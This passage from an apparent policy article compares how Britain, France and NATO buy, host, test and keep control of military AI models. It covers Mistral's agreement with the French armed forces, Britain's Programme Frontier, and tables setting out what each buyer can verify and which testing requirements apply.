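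Britain also has an alternative that most allies lack: the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists to test models independently. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI wrote that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess their own models (Narayan, 2026). The June letter commits the defense ministry to work with the institute to "explore" ways to evaluate any model for any task quickly. This is still an ambition, and the institute's staff would need military testers to write realistic cases. *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for investment in mandatory testing. On paper, JSP 936 already mandates testing for systems in scope, so Britain mainly lacks the people and contract rights to carry it out.

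### Does a national model give more control?

In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company. The agreement gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models. The models are to run on French infrastructure under the management of the ministry's defense AI agency.

France hopes to avoid the dependence that worries Britain. Cole and Wilkinson describe "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster, the fear that Americans could disable technology British forces depend on. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, accepts that American technology is the most advanced and that Britain loses some sovereignty by using it, but argues that Britain can develop its own without giving up the alliance.

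When a model runs on the buyer's own network, as Claude did at the Pentagon, a government blocking the company from supplying updates, repairs or new licenses is a more likely problem than a kill switch. President Trump's order against Anthropic makes that fear reasonable, because a foreign customer would have had no say if the order had also covered exports.

Most of the control in the French arrangement comes from hosting. These are the checks that each kind of buyer could make:

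| Can the buyer verify... | Britain, using an American model in the vendor's cloud | NATO, using Maven | France, running a Mistral model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| the error rate on its own work? | Yes, with its own tests | Yes, with its own tests | Yes, with its own tests |
| which version is running? | Only from the vendor's records | Only if Palantir shares its records | Yes, by checking the file |
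| that the model works if the supplier leaves? | No | Depends on terms and hosting that are not public | Yes, by disconnecting it |
| what the model learned from? | No | No | Only if Mistral discloses it |

A British team that ran an American open-weight model on its own servers could give nearly the same answers as France. But a French company is also subject to French law and French courts, its engineers can more easily get French clearances, and the French government has more influence over it than over a firm in California. That is valuable in a crisis, but a national supplier can still change its usage policy, go bankrupt or accept a foreign buyer, so France needs the same exit terms as any other customer. And if Mistral became the only supplier on French classified networks, France would repeat the Pentagon's mistake of relying on one model.

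Control over a model is also no evidence of its quality. Two of Mistral's small models did badly, one on the ARMOR test and the other in the fine-tuning experiments. These results are only weak evidence about the company's larger models, but they are a reason to test those models as strictly as foreign ones. It is unclear whether the French agreement sets any error limits.

Britain is trying to secure both access to American models and sovereign control over its defense AI. In their June letter, the leaders of the Ministry of Defence promised to work with the US government to get access to leading American models. A month later, the ministry published the notice for *Programme Frontier*, a plan to spend about £100 million on frontier AI, beginning with cyber defense. Under the notice, products that rely on services "hosted or controlled outside the UK" may score lower, and bidders with such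 dependencies should show a route to sovereign control. On 2 December, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two winners of a scheme to back British AI companies.

The two aims can coexist if buyers score bids on control over the model rather than the supplier's nationality. Under the notice's wording, a foreign model that runs on British servers without outside help might score well, while a British product that sends every question to an American cloud might not. The weight given to control should depend on the use. Losing a drafting tool for a week is a nuisance, so accuracy and price matter more. For a system that a force would need in a war the United States had chosen not to join, a slightly less accurate model that nobody else can withdraw may be the better purchase.

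### The requirements side by side

A dash means that no published requirement is apparent.

| | UK: systems within JSP 936 | UK: low-risk office tools | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer must show before fielding | Tests against set targets, across the stated conditions and beyond them | — | Testing and assurance within defined use cases |
| Who signs | The organization, a ministry-wide body, a top civil servant or a minister, depending on the risk | — | — |
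| Who answers for changes | The project team retests; a receiving organization's senior officer accepts the risk | The user, who must check the output | — |
| Binding or advisory | Binding on ministry staff, with tailoring where compliance is impossible | Outside the directive | Agreed principles; certification standard late, present status unclear |
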